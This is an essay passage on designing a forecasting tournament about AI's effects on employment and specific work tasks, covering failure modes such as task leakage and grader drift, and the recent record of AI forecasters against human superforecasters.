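Metaculus tries to isolate the effect of AI with conditional questions. Forecasters expect employment to fall by 0.5% by 2030 if AI stops improving on benchmarks, compared with 0.7% overall. For 2035, the figures are 0.8% and 3.3%. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters expect further AI progress to affect jobs mostly after 2030. AI could become worth using for hundreds of tasks before then without much change in total employment.

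It is also hard to tell why an employment forecast changes. In the first round, forecasters expected the most vulnerable occupations to shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035. By October, the median forecasts for the three occupations with the worst prospects averaged a decline of about 11%. Forecasters may have become less impressed by AI, or they may have expected more demand for software and legal advice.

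Employment is still important to forecast, and the tournament's rules are well written. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sometimes redefines occupations, so the questions specify that the 2025 definitions will apply. A tournament on tasks needs the same protection against changes in accounting software.

### What could go wrong

Tasks can leak: a grader might post one online, or a lab might train on the records it receives from the test. Organisers can check for this by including a few old tasks in each round. If a new model does much better on those than on fresh tasks of similar difficulty, it has probably seen the old ones. Organisers should settle questions only with fresh tasks, which is why the invoice question requires new records every time.

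Graders' standards can drift from one round to the next. To detect this, organisers can slip 20 pieces of work from the first round into every later one. If graders accepted 10 of them in March and accept 15 in September, much of any apparent progress between those rounds may be due to more lenient grading. Organisers could then ask the original graders to mark a sample of the new work.

Too few people may take part. Metaculus's labour questions each had between 23 and 56 human forecasters in October, fewer than the 60 at which Metaculus considers a question well populated. The number may not matter much, since Prieto found no link between the number of forecasters and accuracy when every question had at least 25. A bigger worry is that hardly anyone will change their forecast after a surprising test result, because the median would then show what people thought months ago. Paying a small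 group to update after every round is probably better than attracting a large crowd once. The group should include people who do the tasks.

Participation suffers when questions take years to resolve. Metaculus will award $10,000 of its prize money in 2031 and $20,000 in 2036. To someone who could earn 5% a year on savings, $1,000 in 2036 is worth about $614 in 2026. Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes until the questions resolve. Quarterly tests solve these problems for forecasts up to a year ahead, but an employer may need a forecast for 2030. Organisers can ask about 2030 as well, as long as they don't present a good record on quarterly questions as proof that the longer forecasts are reliable.

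Organisers may choose tasks because they are easy to grade, which could do the most damage because the results would still look good. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that people can evaluate visually, so multimedia work dominates it. A tournament could similarly include spreadsheet tasks with one right answer but leave out difficult phone calls to suppliers. To prevent this, organisers could ask practitioners to log their working hours for a week, draw tasks at random from the logs, and publish which tasks they dropped and why. If they drop half the tasks because no one can agree on a grade, the results apply only to the tasks that remain.

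### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make forecasts for the tournament very cheaply. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. When the blog Astral Codex Ten tried a system from the startup FutureSearch, the answer took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, three AI forecasters could each answer 30 questions per round for four rounds for a total of $2,880.

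The evidence that AIs can forecast well has become much stronger during 2026. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. A single contest involves a lot of luck, but larger comparisons show a similar trend. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance.

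Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. Organisers therefore shouldn't include every bot in the combined forecast. They could let any bot enter the contest but count only those with a good record.

In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim based on its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises several objections:

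- The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how they would have done on later questions.
- They worked mostly alone and rarely updated, although research suggests that teams are more accurate.
- Many questions are easy to answer from existing data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.
- AI may be copying prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

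The first objection is serious. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range. Good Judgment has also argued that Metaculus's professionals beat the bots by a large margin every quarter, but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

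The objection about copying matters most for a tournament on tasks. No market will have a price for invoice reconciliation, and an AI that is good at adjusting other people's estimates might do badly without any to adjust. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did worse than the market price they had received. None clearly beat it after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either, so this isn't a weakness specific to AI.

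AI forecasters may also be unusually bad at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating it. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts don't expect this to continue, since the misses were closely related. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to help, because the forecaster raises all its estimates without working out what would follow from that assumption. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they also did worse on conditional questions.

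*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) offers a more hopeful view from someone who works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. It credits these forecasters with doing a person's week of research in half an hour, but calls their tournament results closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. The speed helps most when there is plenty to read. Before the first round, very little public information would exist about how AI handles these particular tasks, and a bookkeeper who has tried AI on her own invoices might know more than any AI forecaster.

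Organisers should count only forecasts made before each round. They shouldn't choose AI forecasters based on their success at "predicting" past events. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines return later information even when the user sets a date limit, and that models sometimes know about events after their official training cut-off. The AI forecasters should get the same description of the tasks as everyone else and no access to the files.

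It also makes sense to publish the bots' forecasts separately from the human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for other subjects, placing answers and reasons from three AI forecasters beside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community. If the bots' forecast is a 20% chance that AI will be useful for invoices by September and the bookkeepers' is 60%, readers can compare their reasons.

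A tournament like this would meet most of Hatch's conditions for a fair contest between people and AI, because both would get the same questions, starting time, information and scoring. He also wants enough questions for the results to be meaningful, which is harder to achieve. Thirty tasks that all depend on the same few models provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated questions, so one year of results would probably reveal a difference in skill only if the difference was large.
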